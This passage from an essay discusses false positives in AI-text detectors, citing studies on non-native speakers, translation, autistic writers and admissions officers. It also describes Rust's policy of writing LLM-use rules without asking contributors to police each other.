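Newer results are more mixed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that in Czech, essays by non-native speakers were less predictable on average than those by native speakers. This is the opposite of the English pattern, so a bias in one language may not exist in another.

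But many free detectors are still poor. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers from 2018 to 2022. The false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by a native speaker changed the rates unpredictably, raising one detector's from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowering another's from 16.7% to 7.6%.

Translation is a particular problem for automatic labels. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* notes that Pangram's makers list AI translations among the material their detector is not meant to judge. A researcher who writes a post in Spanish and has a model translate it could get the same label on the EA Forum as someone who typed a one-line prompt.

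Some autistic writers also believe that detectors single them out. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector from 2019, and it flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general ones. The difference is small, they could only guess which posters were autistic, and a 2019 detector is a poor guide to current ones.

People may change how they write to avoid suspicion, as McGraw did. Hale (2026) reports in *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* that professional content creators share this worry. It matters little if an Oxide employee has to reword one press release, but a writer who gives up a favourite phrase because chatbots also use it may sound less like herself.

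Getting rid of detectors would not end false suspicion, because people would still guess. In the admissions study, five officers judged whether AI had written a sample of essays. They thought AI had probably written some of them, but GPTZero classed about a third of those as not AI-generated. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers allowed for essay quality and whether GPTZero had flagged them. An applicant can challenge a detector's result, but may never learn that an officer suspected them.

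### Rules without detectives

Rust's developers admit that many clauses of their policy are unenforceable. They want to "force a choice between following the policy and intentionally violating it", rather than catch everyone. Without a written rule, a contributor can post a generated comment and later say he didn't know that anyone would mind. The developers treat lying about LLM use as the most serious offence, and it leads first to a warning and then possibly to a ban.

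They also tell contributors that "it's not your job to play detective" and that style is not evidence. They think second-language speakers, neurodivergent people and people who explain too much are the most likely to be falsely accused. They ask contributors to point anyone who has clearly broken the rules to the policy, and to report less certain cases privately to the moderators rather than accuse anyone in public.

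This approach will let some generated comments through, and it may suit Rust better than a large forum. Rust's reviewers have to examine each proposed change anyway, so they can reject a bad one without knowing who wrote it. LessWrong's moderators get many posts from strangers every day and can't question every author, so they have more reason to screen posts with a detector first.

A flag can still be a reason to look more closely. Karr and colleagues recommend examining drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work before punishing anyone. Drafts and revision histories can help show who wrote the words, but an honest writer may not have kept them. Asking the author to explain a difficult paragraph takes only a few minutes and will show whether the author understands it, though it won't settle who wrote it.
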